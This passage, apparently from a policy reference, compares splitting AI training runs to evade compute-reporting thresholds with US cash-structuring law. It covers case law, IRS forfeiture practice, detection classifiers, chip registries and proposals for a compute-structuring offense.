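These experiments used about 117 GPU-hours in total, on machines with at most eight GPUs, while a frontier run can use tens of thousands of chips for months. Larger runs may be easier to detect, because the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several GPUs at once. The undisguised training runs were mainly supervised training and fine-tuning. Rahman and Tajdari list no separate group for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating attempts, as it would in inference. State laws count reinforcement learning toward the compute total, so a provider would need to know how well the classifier recognizes it.

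### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent would be a serious problem if hidden training were rare. Suppose customers declare a million jobs to be something other than training, and 1 in 10,000 of them really is training. The classifier would produce:

100 × 0.989 ≈ 99 correct flags

999,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 30,597 false flags

Only about 1 in 310 flags would be correct. In the earlier banking example, about 1 in 12 alerts was correct, because structuring was 20 times as common and the false-positive rate was lower. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4 percent of the runs their classifier labeled as training were in fact training, but about 62 percent of all their runs were training. Few providers would find hidden training in so large a share of their jobs.

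This calculation also assumes that the classifier detects hidden training as often as it detected training in the full collection. If it detected only 43 percent, as it did with the disguise that was hardest to detect, it would produce 43 correct flags and more than 30,000 false ones.

Earlier classifiers had told AI jobs apart with about 95 percent accuracy on a research dataset, but Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggested that providers collect declarations from customers and follow up when the classifier is uncertain, much as a bank analyst reviews an alert before filing a suspicious activity report (SAR).

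Checking a job repeatedly would help only a little. The classifier needs just 5 to 30 seconds of readings, so a provider could test a month-long job thousands of times. Repeated tests would remove random errors, but a harmless job that resembles training will probably resemble it in every test.

Looking only at large jobs would help more. If a provider had 1,000 jobs big enough to matter, and one was hidden training, the classifier would flag about 31 harmless jobs and probably the hidden one. Most flags would still be wrong, but a small team could investigate 32 customers.

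The provider could also raise the score at which the classifier flags a job, but the classifier would then miss more hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to prefer a sensitive setting and providers a lenient one, since providers don't want to trouble paying customers. A law that relied on the classifier would have to specify who chooses the setting.

### Training spread over many sites

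Seferis and Fist found one case their method would miss, a parallel run whose parts exchange almost no data. They thought such a run unlikely at the frontier, partly because researchers had tested this kind of training only on models of up to about a billion parameters. Rahman reports that by 2026 a published run had reached 72 billion parameters.

Rahman modeled training spread over many small sites and found it feasible at extra cost. This result is an extrapolation, since the 72-billion-parameter run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold, and Rahman acknowledges considerable uncertainty at the largest scales. It is still a reason not to depend entirely on large cloud companies to detect split runs.

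Rahman considers several ways to detect such training but rejects government limits on internet speeds, which would burden everyone else, and monitoring of internet traffic, which would probably not work. The more promising measures involve finding the chips and the people who operate them.

A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or retire an AI chip. Spreading out a training run makes it less efficient, so the developer needs more chips and has more to account for. Rahman rates registries with location checks as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against governments. Registries would work less well if many existing chips remained unregistered.

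Location checks would show whether registered chips are where their owners say they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the answer takes. If the answer arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometers, because no signal can travel faster than light. Servers in several places could narrow the location further. If many chips stopped answering, that would also be a warning. But today's chips don't have this feature, and manufacturers could not add it to many chips already in use.

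Whistleblower rewards need no new hardware. A run spread over hundreds of sites takes more people to install and maintain the machines than one in a single building, and any of them could report it. Rahman would model the rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. A bill called the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by the time Rahman wrote in May 2026, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. The bill would not cover unauthorized training, so Rahman proposes a parallel program. Rewards would work much less well against a foreign government, whose employees may have no safe way to claim them.

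Inspectors could also visit suspected sites at short notice. Rahman cites the nuclear inspections the United States and Russia conducted under a treaty allowing each side up to 18 a year. Evidence from one site could lead inspectors to the rest of a network, but a run designed to tolerate failures could continue without that site. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections of suspected sites.

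Finally, investigators could audit companies they suspect of secretly buying large amounts of computing hardware. Rahman compares this to finding people who structure cash. The hardware purchases may be easier to trace than structured deposits. Splitting cash requires little more than extra trips to the bank, while a developer who splits a training run has to buy additional chips and find places to put them. In a market economy, a private company would leave records with sellers, landlords and banks.

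## Making the splitting itself a crime

Aggregation rules and suspicious activity reports (SARs) both rely on the bank to detect and report split transactions. Before 1986, no federal statute explicitly prohibited customers from splitting their cash transactions, and judges disagreed about whether customers who did so had broken any law.

### The customer who had no duty

On November 13, 1980, a man named Anzalone bought three checks totaling more than $25,000 from the Haymarket Cooperative Bank in Boston. Over the next few weeks he bought nine more, worth $75,000. None of the twelve exceeded $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. Prosecutors charged Anzalone, but not the bank, with concealing a material fact from the government and violating the reporting law. A jury convicted him on both counts.

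The First Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court, threw out the convictions in *United States v. Anzalone*. Congress had allowed the Treasury to require reports from customers as well as banks, but the Treasury's regulation required them only from banks. Neither the statute nor the regulation prohibited a customer from dividing a transaction. GAO had pointed out the same gap to Congress in 1981. The court held that a criminal law must give fair warning, and that if the government wanted to impose a duty on customers, it should put that duty in writing.

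A concurring judge was less comfortable about the purchases on November 13, when Anzalone bought one check at one branch and two from different tellers at another. The bank had a duty to report the total for that day, and the judge thought hiding facts from a bank with that duty was different from arranging purchases so that no duty arose.

The Eleventh Circuit had gone further in 1983, when it upheld the conviction of a customer who had used about 21 cashier's checks, some in false names, to move $185,200. By 1986 the appeals courts disagreed, according to the dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), so the same deposits could be a crime in one part of the country and legal in another.

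### What section 5324 forbids

Congress closed the gap in October 1986 with a new section 5324 of title 31. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, nobody may do any of the following "for the purpose of evading" a cash report:

- cause a bank to fail to file a required report;
- cause a bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement;
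- structure a transaction, or help someone else to structure one.

An attempt is also a crime, so prosecutors don't have to show that the plan worked. Parallel provisions cover cash carried across the border and cash payments to businesses such as car dealers. Since 2001 the section has also covered geographic targeting orders. If a customer in a Texas ZIP code with a $1,000 threshold splits $1,800 into two $900 transfers to avoid a report, they commit the same crime as someone who splits $18,000 elsewhere.

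The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to ten if the person was also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

The section does not require that the money come from a crime, so a lawful source is no defense. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a defendant who made deposits of $5,000 to nearly $10,000 at different branches over several weeks. The jury convicted him based on two transactions on a single day.

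### Ratzlaf and the casino debt

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000, but could accept a cashier's check for the whole debt without filing a report. The casino provided a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks.

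The banks told him they also had to report large cash transactions. Ratzlaf then bought cashier's checks for $9,500 each at different banks and used them to pay $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one check each, learned that the bank would have to file a report, and canceled. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more checks. Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife and the casino employee who had gone with them.

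Ratzlaf admitted that he had known about the banks' duty to report and had meant to avoid the reports, but he said he hadn't known structuring was illegal. Section 5324 had no penalty of its own at the time, and the general penalty section applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law. The trial judge told the jury it could convict Ratzlaf if he knew about the reporting duty and meant to avoid the reports, and the jury convicted him.

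On January 11, 1994, the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, five to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew his structuring was unlawful. Section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" would be meaningless unless it required something more. Appeals courts had also read "willfully" in neighboring provisions to require a purpose to disobey the law.

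The government argued that nobody structures cash innocently. Ginsburg disagreed. A shop owner, for example, might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. She also noted that some forms of splitting are legal, citing an 1873 decision which accepted that a person could pay a $20 debt with two $10 checks to avoid a stamp tax on checks of $20 or more.

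Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, relied on the ordinary rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He thought a person acts willfully by deliberately preventing a report he knows the bank must file. He rejected the comparison with taxes because legal tax avoidance is an accepted part of the tax system, while evading a cash report deprives the government of all the information the report was meant to provide. He also had good evidence of what Congress wanted. A 1986 Senate report said that someone who bought two $9,000 checks so that banks would not report $18,000 could face criminal liability, and it did not mention whether the buyer had to know this was illegal.

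Ginsburg's reading fits the statute's words better, though the history favors Blackmun's. The difference mattered greatly in practice because few customers had heard of the crime. The Treasury had considered making banks warn them, but withdrew the proposal in 1989. FinCEN's leaflet for bank customers, *Notice to Customers*, now explains that splitting cash to avoid a report is illegal.

According to *Structuring*, part of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not looked for evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal. People already convicted also asked courts to reopen their cases. In *United States v. Khalife*, the defendants had deposited more than $12 million in cash, but the government conceded that it could not prove they knew structuring was illegal. It charged them with conspiracy to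 defraud the United States instead.

On March 21, 1994, the House passed a bill to overturn the decision. Representative Stephen Neal told the House that prosecutors would need to prove only an intent to evade the reporting requirement, according to the Congressional Record's *General Leave* (1994). The final law, which took effect on September 23, gave section 5324 its own penalty clause that omitted the word "willfully."

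### How prosecutors prove purpose

Under the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. MacPherson* (2005), prosecutors must prove that the defendant structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement. Defendants rarely state their intent, so prosecutors often rely on the pattern of transactions as evidence of it.

William MacPherson, a New York police officer who also owned rental property, deposited $258,100 in cash in 32 transactions over four months. None exceeded $10,000, and 23 were between $9,000 and $9,200. On each of six days, he deposited exactly $9,000 at each of three banks. Prosecutors didn't claim that the money came from crime. They suggested that he had hidden it from a man who was suing him and began depositing it after settling the lawsuit.

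The trial judge set aside the jury's guilty verdict for lack of evidence about MacPherson's knowledge and intent, but the appeals court restored it. MacPherson apparently had the cash all along and could have deposited it in one trip, so a jury could infer that he went to the trouble of making 32 deposits to avoid the reports. His bank had also filed reports on his earlier withdrawals of $40,000 to $80,000, which made it more likely that he knew about the reporting rule.

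The same court, the Second Circuit, reached the opposite result in *United States v. Taylor* (2016). Dewey Taylor ran a liquor store in Buffalo that took in a lot of cash. On seven occasions over 20 months, he split more than $10,000 into two or three deposits on the same day. On May 9, 2008, for example, he put $9,100 into the store's account and $2,000 into his own. He nearly always handed the deposits to the same teller within minutes of each other. The credit union's policy was to add such deposits together and report them.

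Taylor also made 17 single deposits above $10,000 during the same period, including two of $10,100. Someone trying to avoid reports would be unlikely to make such deposits. The court reversed his structuring convictions but upheld his conviction for conspiring to distribute cocaine. The two cases suggest that a pattern is strong evidence only if it is consistent and has no better explanation.

### Insurance, paperwork and Dennis Hastert

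Suppose a shop's insurance covers no more than $9,000 in cash, so the owner goes to the bank whenever the till reaches that amount. She may deposit $9,000 several times a week without triggering a report. This is legal because her purpose is to keep her cash insured. The Senate report quoted in Blackmun's dissent said that a person who splits cash "for any other reasons" would not be liable.

Her deposits look much like MacPherson's. She also lacks Taylor's best evidence, because her insurance gives her a reason never to deposit more than $10,000. An investigator would have to check the policy and compare the deposits with the shop's sales. At trial, the government would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she wanted to avoid the reports. Knowing about the $10,000 rule would not be enough to convict her.

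A customer who splits a deposit to avoid paperwork has a much weaker defense. If he brings in $12,000, learns that the teller must take his details for a report, and deposits $6,000 that day and the rest the next to save time, his purpose is to prevent the report. The statute has no exception for harmless reasons. The same is true of Ginsburg's shop owner who fears an audit, now that Congress has removed the willfulness requirement. Blackmun doubted that the law would cover her if she had real business reasons for frequent deposits, but the government's lawyer had conceded that it could prosecute her.

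A jury may still be sympathetic. In 1992 the Third Circuit thought jurors could accept a man's explanation that he had split a cash gift partly out of fear of burglars. That was a civil case about the money, and its reasoning is hard to reconcile with a criminal statute under which only the defendant's intent to avoid the report matters.

Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, admitted that he split cash withdrawals to avoid bank reports. In 2010 he agreed to pay $3.5 million to a person he had wronged decades earlier, partly to keep the matter secret. According to the *Plea Agreement* of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, he began with fifteen cash withdrawals of $50,000 each. His banks asked him about them in April 2012. From July 2012 to December 2014, he withdrew $952,000 in at least 106 withdrawals, each below $10,000.

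Hastert's crime was making those smaller withdrawals. He was taking money from accounts he controlled, and his earlier $50,000 withdrawals were not structuring. He changed the amounts after the banks questioned him, which is very strong circumstantial evidence of his purpose. He also falsely told the FBI that he was keeping the cash. He pleaded guilty to structuring, and prosecutors agreed to drop a separate charge of making a false statement.

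The sentencing guidelines recommended no more than six months in prison. Judge Thomas Durkin gave Dennis Hastert 15 months and called him a "serial child molester," according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge calls Dennis Hastert a 'serial child molester'*. Prosecutors said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement by the United States Attorney's Office Following the Sentencing* that they had charged the crimes "that could still be prosecuted." Structuring law let them punish a man whose much worse conduct they couldn't prosecute. The case shows how a reporting offense can become a substitute for a charge that prosecutors can't bring, even if many people will find the result satisfying.

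### How often prosecutors use the law

Convictions for structuring are now rare. TRAC, a Syracuse University research center that compiles federal enforcement records, had counted four in fiscal year 2026 by July, with more than two months of the year left (*Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). The count may omit cases in which structuring was a secondary charge. TRAC's *Government Regulatory Prosecutions for March 2026* (2026) lists structuring as the lead charge in one of that month's regulatory cases, compared with ten for wire fraud and four for bulk cash smuggling.

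Banks, by contrast, mentioned structuring on SARs more than 900,000 times a year from 2019 to 2023. Even if the true number of convictions were a hundred times higher, only a tiny share of those reports could lead to one. Someone who structures today therefore has little reason to expect a conviction for it. The law may still deter people, but nobody can count the customers who decided not to split their cash.

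### What AI laws already reach

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act do not appear to make splitting a training run an offense in itself. They don't need to for the simplest kinds of splitting, because the reporting duty falls on the developer itself. In Anzalone's case the duty belonged to the bank, which is why he escaped punishment. A developer that splits a run among several cloud companies and says nothing about a model over California's threshold breaks the law, whatever its reason for splitting the run.

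The penalties are modest, though. SB 53 allows civil fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only against developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that hid its total compute would violate the Act without facing that fine. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine negligent violations as well as deliberate ones, so it doesn't have to prove why a developer split the work.

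Rules against false statements cover some of the rest. In Europe, the same fines apply to a provider that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. New York's general criminal law prohibits filing a document with a public office knowing it contains a false statement. But a developer that considers itself below an American threshold may never file anything that could be false.

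Prosecutors charged both Anzalone and Hastert under section 1001 of title 18, the federal ban on false statements, which covers only matters within federal jurisdiction. Since Executive Order 14110 ended, developers have had no general duty to report their training compute to the federal government. Failing to disclose it would therefore generally not be a crime, though lying about it to a federal investigator still could be.

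### Evasion in export and merger law

American export rules come closer to section 5324. Section 764.2(h) of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations prohibits any action taken "with intent to evade" the export rules or a license. Other parts of section 764.2 prohibit attempting a violation, helping someone else commit one, and hiding facts from the government. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

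This clause could apply to the November 2026 rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, which adds up the capacity of linked data centers. If an exporter hid the link between two sites so that each seemed below the license threshold, that would look like evasion. But if the sites really were separate and the customer used them for unrelated work, the exporter could reasonably argue that it had complied.

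The export rules don't cover an American developer that splits a run among American data centers for its own use. They control who gets access to chips and have no threshold for the total compute used to train a model.

Merger law deals with avoidance without making it a separate crime. Companies must notify the federal government before completing a merger or acquisition above a certain value, then wait while officials review it. Under 16 CFR 801.90, the government disregards any transaction or device used to avoid this duty and looks at the substance of the deal. If a buyer splits one purchase into two to stay below the threshold, the duty to notify applies as if it were one purchase. Companies that don't file can be fined daily.

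In 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations of this kind. The US government said they had used a specially created company to transfer Toshiba's medical equipment business before notifying regulators.

A similar rule for compute would help mainly where present laws leave a gap. For example, successive companies can each modify a model while staying below the EU's one-third threshold. Under such a rule, the Commission could combine the contributions of two companies that had divided the work to stay below the threshold, but it would have no reason to do so for unconnected companies that had found the same model online.

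### The case for a compute-structuring offense

Seferis and Fist are mainly concerned with detecting compute structuring, so the argument for punishing it needs spelling out. It depends on five premises:

1. A developer can divide or disguise training in ways that avoid a legal duty even when the law adds up the pieces.
2. Some developers will have enough to gain from doing so.
3. Doing so deprives the government of information that the law entitles it to.
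4. Courts can distinguish these developers from others that split training for ordinary reasons.
5. A specific offense would deter them better than existing duties and penalties.

The size of the gap that aggregation leaves, if any, depends on the law. State laws already count all the compute used to train one model, and a legislature could cover merged models or successive developers by improving its definitions. The gap would be much larger under Egan and Heim's proposal, in which cloud providers check and report their customers. A developer that divided a run between two providers to stay below each one's threshold would be in Anzalone's position, because the reporting duty would belong to the providers and nothing would forbid the customer from splitting the run.

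The incentive to split is also uncertain. Transparency reports cost little compared with a training run that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and no developer is publicly known to have split a run to avoid filing one. A law with heavier duties would give developers more reason to split runs. For example, under the training ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a developer that wanted a model above the threshold could obtain it only by evading the ban.

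The third premise fails for a developer that trains just below the threshold. If a company plans a model at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, reads the law, and trains a smaller one at 9.5 × 10^25 instead, it hasn't hidden anything, because the legislature chose not to require reports on models of that size. A customer who deposits $9,500 of his $12,000 still has the other $2,500, whereas this developer never did the remaining training. An offense copied word for word from the cash rules might cover the developer anyway, since its purpose was to avoid a report.

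Proving purpose would be harder than in MacPherson's case, because he had no obvious practical reason to visit three banks in a day. A developer may use three cloud companies because no single one has enough chips, or to get a better price, or to protect the run against a failure at one site. It may also pause training to test the model for dangerous abilities. Regulators should want such pauses, and a vague offense could discourage them.

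Prosecutors would have some advantages, however. A large training run involves budgets, contracts, technical plans and many employees, any of whom might keep a message or report what they saw. A large developer could hardly claim not to know about the threshold. The pattern of jobs alone would rarely be enough to convict, but an internal plan to move a run once it reached 9 × 10^25 operations, at extra cost and with no technical benefit, would be good evidence.

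A $1 million fine may not deter a company that can afford a frontier model, though the prospect of prison might deter the executives who approve the plan. But a severe maximum sentence will do little to deter splitting if the authorities never find it, and they would still need records from developers or providers to do so. States could increase deterrence more simply by raising the fine in their laws for failing to report and applying it to every frontier developer.

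The argument is therefore weak for laws that already count compute by model and put the duty on the developer. It is much stronger for a system that relies on reports from cloud providers, or for a ban on training above a threshold.

### What a workable rule would need

The elements below are this reference's own analysis, based on the experience with section 5324.

| Element | Cash law | Suggested compute rule |
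|---|---|---|
| Total | Usually a sum above $10,000, though not necessarily at one bank or on one day | One model's training must exceed the threshold |
| Purpose | To evade the report | To evade a specific duty, where the developer would not otherwise have split the work that way |
| Knowledge | Of the bank's reporting duty | Of the duty; for prison, also that the conduct was illegal |
| Disclosure | No express defense | No offense if the regulator had the full total in time |
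| Consequence | Up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases | Count the pieces together, then fine; prison only for serious deception |

Requiring the total to exceed the threshold would protect developers that choose to train smaller models. The Senate similarly said in its 1986 report that splitting $2,000 into four payments of $500 would not be an offense, because a single $2,000 payment would not require a report either. For compute, the rule would also have to specify which work belongs to one model. Otherwise a court would have to settle questions about merging and distillation during a criminal trial.

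Courts applying the purpose test would have to deal with mixed motives. Suppose a developer moves half its training to a second provider because the first has run out of chips, and its managers are pleased that neither provider will have to file a report. The developer would have moved the work anyway, so it should not be guilty. If the first provider had plenty of chips and the move doubled the cost, avoiding the threshold would be a much more likely explanation. The *MacPherson* court used similar reasoning when it relied on the extra trouble MacPherson had taken.

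Congress had a practical reason to remove the requirement, established in Ratzlaf, that prosecutors prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Ordinary bank customers seldom leave evidence of what they know about the law. Companies that train frontier models have lawyers and compliance staff, so they are more likely to have records of what their executives knew. The same requirement in a law against splitting training compute would therefore hinder prosecutors less, and it would protect an engineer who followed instructions without knowing their legal purpose.

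A disclosure defense would give honest developers a simple way to avoid suspicion. Taylor's split deposits looked innocent partly because he gave them to the same teller, who could add them up. A developer could likewise give the regulator a list of its training jobs and their combined compute before the reporting deadline, and then divide the work however it liked.

The same rule should cover a cloud company that knowingly helps a customer evade the threshold, as section 5324 covers people who assist in structuring cash. A provider that knows about the whole plan and arranges the separate accounts is like the casino employee who accompanied Ratzlaf to the banks. Renting out chips for part of a run should not by itself be an offense, because a provider often can't see what the customer is doing elsewhere.

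## Lawful people caught by structuring enforcement

Few people are now convicted of structuring, but the government can also take the money. Between 2005 and 2012, the IRS, the federal tax agency, seized cash about 2,500 times on suspicion of structuring. Many of the owners ran small businesses and had earned the money legally.

### A case against the money

In criminal forfeiture, a court convicts someone of a crime and orders them to give up the property involved. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself, so the cases have names like *United States v. $32,820.56 in United States Currency*. The owner need not be charged with a crime, since the process is "not dependent on" a criminal prosecution, according to the IRS manual *Civil Seizure and Forfeiture*.

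*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, describes the usual steps in a seizure. An agent lists the suspicious deposits in a sworn statement. If a judge finds a reasonable basis for believing that a crime occurred (probable cause), the judge issues a warrant and the agent takes the money from the bank. The owner typically finds out afterward, and can ask for some of the money back or file a claim contesting the seizure. An owner who does neither loses all of it without a hearing.

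Once an owner files a claim, prosecutors have 90 days to sue. They must show that structuring more likely than not occurred, a much lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt needed to convict. They must still prove that the customer meant to avoid the bank's report, but only if the case goes to trial.

### A restaurant and a convenience store

Carole Hinders ran a Mexican restaurant in Arnolds Park, Iowa, that took only cash and checks. In May 2013 the IRS seized the $32,820.56 in the restaurant's checking account. An agent had reviewed ten months of bank statements showing more than $315,000 in deposits, none above $10,000, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *United States v. $32,820.56 in United States Currency* (Colloton, 2016).

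The agent interviewed Hinders on the day of the seizure. She agreed that she had kept deposits below $10,000, and said her mother, who used to do the books, had told her this would "avoid paperwork at the bank." The agent recalled that she knew about the reporting requirement and at first denied splitting her cash, but Hinders said she had been thinking of the bank's internal paperwork and didn't know that the bank had to report anything to the government. If her account is true, she lacked the knowledge that structuring requires.

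In December 2014, 19 months after the seizure, the government dropped the case and returned the money, so no court decided who was right. Hinders told the Institute for Justice (2014), the public interest law firm that represented her, that she had wanted a trial to clear her name. The government had asked the court to dismiss the case "without prejudice," which left it free to sue again. The appeals court held that she therefore hadn't "substantially prevailed," so the government didn't have to pay her lawyers' fees. One judge agreed with the result but wrote separately to criticize the government for pursuing what was "at most a technical violation."

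Lyndon McLellan ran a convenience store in Fairmont, North Carolina. In July 2014 the IRS took his entire business account, $107,702.66. According to the Institute for Justice, which represented him, he told the agents that his checks to suppliers would now bounce, and they replied that they could do nothing. Prosecutors filed a forfeiture case in December, two months after the IRS had announced that it would generally stop pursuing such cases. Prosecutors at first offered to return half the money.

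In May 2015 the local US attorney dropped the case, citing a new Justice Department policy (Quinn 2015, *Federal Government to Return $107,702 Seized From North Carolina Convenience Store Owner*). McLellan got his money back in June, but by then he had run up nearly $20,000 in lawyers' and accountants' fees. The government again asked for a dismissal without prejudice. This time the judge refused and closed the case for good (The Robesonian, *Judge dismisses IRS case against local businessman*), so McLellan could seek reimbursement of his fees, which Hinders had been denied.

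### How common these cases were

*Seize First, Question Later* (Carpenter and Salzman, 2015) used IRS data that the Institute for Justice obtained through a freedom of information request. It counted 2,501 seizures for suspected structuring from 2005 to 2012, worth $242.6 million. Annual seizures rose from 114 to 639 over that period. Half of the seizures were for less than about $34,000, roughly what Hinders lost. About 86 percent were civil, and only one in five led to a criminal structuring case, according to The New York Times (2014).

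More than a third of the seizures were civil and based only on suspected structuring. Another 48 percent were also civil, but the IRS suspected that the structuring hid some other crime. The data don't show whether it ever proved such a crime.

The inspector general's auditors read the case files for a random sample of 306 of the 431 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized money through the civil process, mainly for structuring. They dropped five cases that didn't qualify and couldn't determine where the money came from in another 23. They found that 252 of the other 278, or 91 percent, involved lawfully obtained money and no illegal activity except the alleged structuring and, in some cases, tax violations. Even if all 23 unclear cases involved crime, the figure would be 84 percent.

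The IRS had identified tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million. Some of these owners may have been hiding income, since the auditors found little sign that anyone had checked their taxes. Only five of the 301 files showed any evidence of an ordinary tax audit, which was the obvious way to check.

Agents rarely asked for an explanation before they took the money. Of 235 files with enough detail to review, six showed that agents had interviewed the owner and used the answers when applying for the warrant. In 68 of the 235, the owner had also made some transactions above $10,000, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid reports. Later, 54 owners gave explanations that the auditors considered reasonable, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could keep. In 43 of those cases, the auditors found no evidence that the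 IRS had considered the explanation.

The Dehko family's supermarket near Detroit had an insurance policy that covered cash losses of up to $10,000. The IRS seized $35,651 from the store's account anyway, and the family waited almost a year to get it back.

The results were also uneven. A car dealer who denied structuring lost all of the roughly $262,000 that agents had seized. The same field office handled the case of a gun dealer who had split $940,000 in deposits to avoid a tax audit. He got back $450,000 of the $500,000 seized. In at least 37 cases, prosecutors appeared to offer not to bring charges as part of a settlement. An innocent owner has good reason to accept such an offer, since losing part of a bank account is better than risking prison. Only one owner in the sample took the case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed its deadline.

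### The government's defense

Richard Weber, who led the IRS's criminal investigators, replied that they had never broken the law. He wrote that the structuring statute does not distinguish between legal and illegal money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. Other officials added that a judge approved the warrants, and that an owner who heard about an investigation could empty the account before agents could seize the money.

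Some of the auditors' figures support the government. Of the 229 owners whose interviews they reviewed, 141 knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping theirs below $10,000. Thirty-nine, some of whom may also be among the 141, said they wanted to hide their transactions from the government. Many of these people probably committed the crime as Congress defined it. But the owners who knew about "some type of form" may have known no more than Hinders said she did, and agents had told only five of the 229 that they could remain silent.

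Weber was right about the statute, but according to the IRS's manual, the seizure program existed to disrupt criminal enterprises, and most of these cases didn't involve one. The judges' approval is less reassuring than it sounds, because a judge who saw only a list of deposits couldn't know about an insurance policy.

Money may also have influenced which cases agents pursued. State and local agencies that helped with a case could receive up to 80 percent of what the government kept. Of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2015, $25.3 million went to other agencies. Sharing the money gave agencies a reason to prefer a quick seizure to a long investigation, though it doesn't prove that anyone seized money for profit.

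### What changed after 2014

On October 17, 2014, the IRS said it would no longer seize lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in "exceptional circumstances" and with a senior official's approval. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015, focusing on people who structure cash to hide serious crime. IRS investigations with civil seizures for structuring had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they fell to 22 in 2015.

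The IRS policy did not cover earlier seizures. In June 2016 the agency began sending about 1,860 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back, and it had received 454 requests by the time of the audit. The inspector general wanted the agency to return the $17.1 million without waiting for requests, because people who had once feared prosecution might not want to contact the IRS again. The agency preferred to decide each request separately.

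In July 2019, Congress limited the IRS's power to seize money for structuring, in section 1201 of the *Taxpayer First Act*. The IRS may now seize such money only if it came from an illegal source or if someone structured it to conceal another crime. It must try to notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner then asks for a hearing within 30 days, the IRS must return the money unless a court holds one and finds probable cause, normally within another 30 days. The Act largely wrote existing policy into law, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Law Making It Harder for IRS to Seize Money* points out, but the agency can't reverse a statute on its own.

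Structuring lawful money is still a crime, and after a conviction the court must order the defendant to forfeit the money involved. The 2019 limits in the U.S. Code's *Search and forfeiture of monetary instruments* apply only to the IRS, so other federal agencies keep the broader power. The IRS can also still investigate the owner. Under the IRS manual's *Roles, Responsibilities, and Authorities* (2024), agents should consider a criminal tax investigation when the structured money is lawful.

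The Act also did not settle who pays the owner's legal fees when the government drops a forfeiture case. In a more recent case, the government returned about $1.2 million to Ross after a dismissal without prejudice. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit denied him fees for the same reason that Hinders lost hers. Ross has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which supports him.

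### A research group cut off by mistake

No AI developer is known to have lost access to computing power in this way, and few university groups come near the thresholds in current law. A lower threshold would change that. For example, a country could ban training above 10^24 FLOP, the level in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and make cloud companies report large jobs to a central office.

A university group uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP at one provider to train a model on medical records. When its credits there run out, it copies its software and data to a second provider and uses another 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train a separate model on DNA sequences. Each run costs about $830,000 at $2 per chip-hour on the chips assumed earlier. The central office has records of one customer, a large transfer between providers, and two consecutive jobs totaling 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It concludes that the group has split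 a banned run, and both providers suspend its accounts.

The group hasn't broken the rule, because neither model exceeds the threshold. But it can't get to its saved work, its reserved chips go to somebody else, and its grant may run out before anyone reviews the case.

A few questions would probably have cleared this up. A model trained from scratch makes almost random predictions at first, so its recorded error starts high. If the second job had continued the first, its error would normally have started much lower. An inspector could check the training logs against saved copies of both models without publishing either. When hidden training is rare, most automated flags are likely to be wrong, so regulators should make these kinds of checks before they suspend anyone.

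The IRS had a reason to seize money before asking questions, since an owner can empty a bank account in minutes. A training run takes longer, which leaves time to ask questions before stopping it. In a 100-day run, the developer completes only another 3 percent during three days of questions, and the provider can preserve its records in that time. The argument for waiting is weaker when a run is nearly finished.

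A prompt hearing would carry over too, though 30 days is too long for a group that has reserved chips for a month. A deadline of several days would be better, and access should be restored unless the regulator can justify the suspension. The regulator should also have to show a link to a substantive breach, as the IRS now must. For compute, it would need evidence that the jobs trained one model, that the model's total compute exceeded the threshold, and that the developer had ignored a duty or a ban; use of two providers wouldn't be enough. If the regulator drops the case, it should pay the group's reasonable costs, whatever form the dismissal takes.

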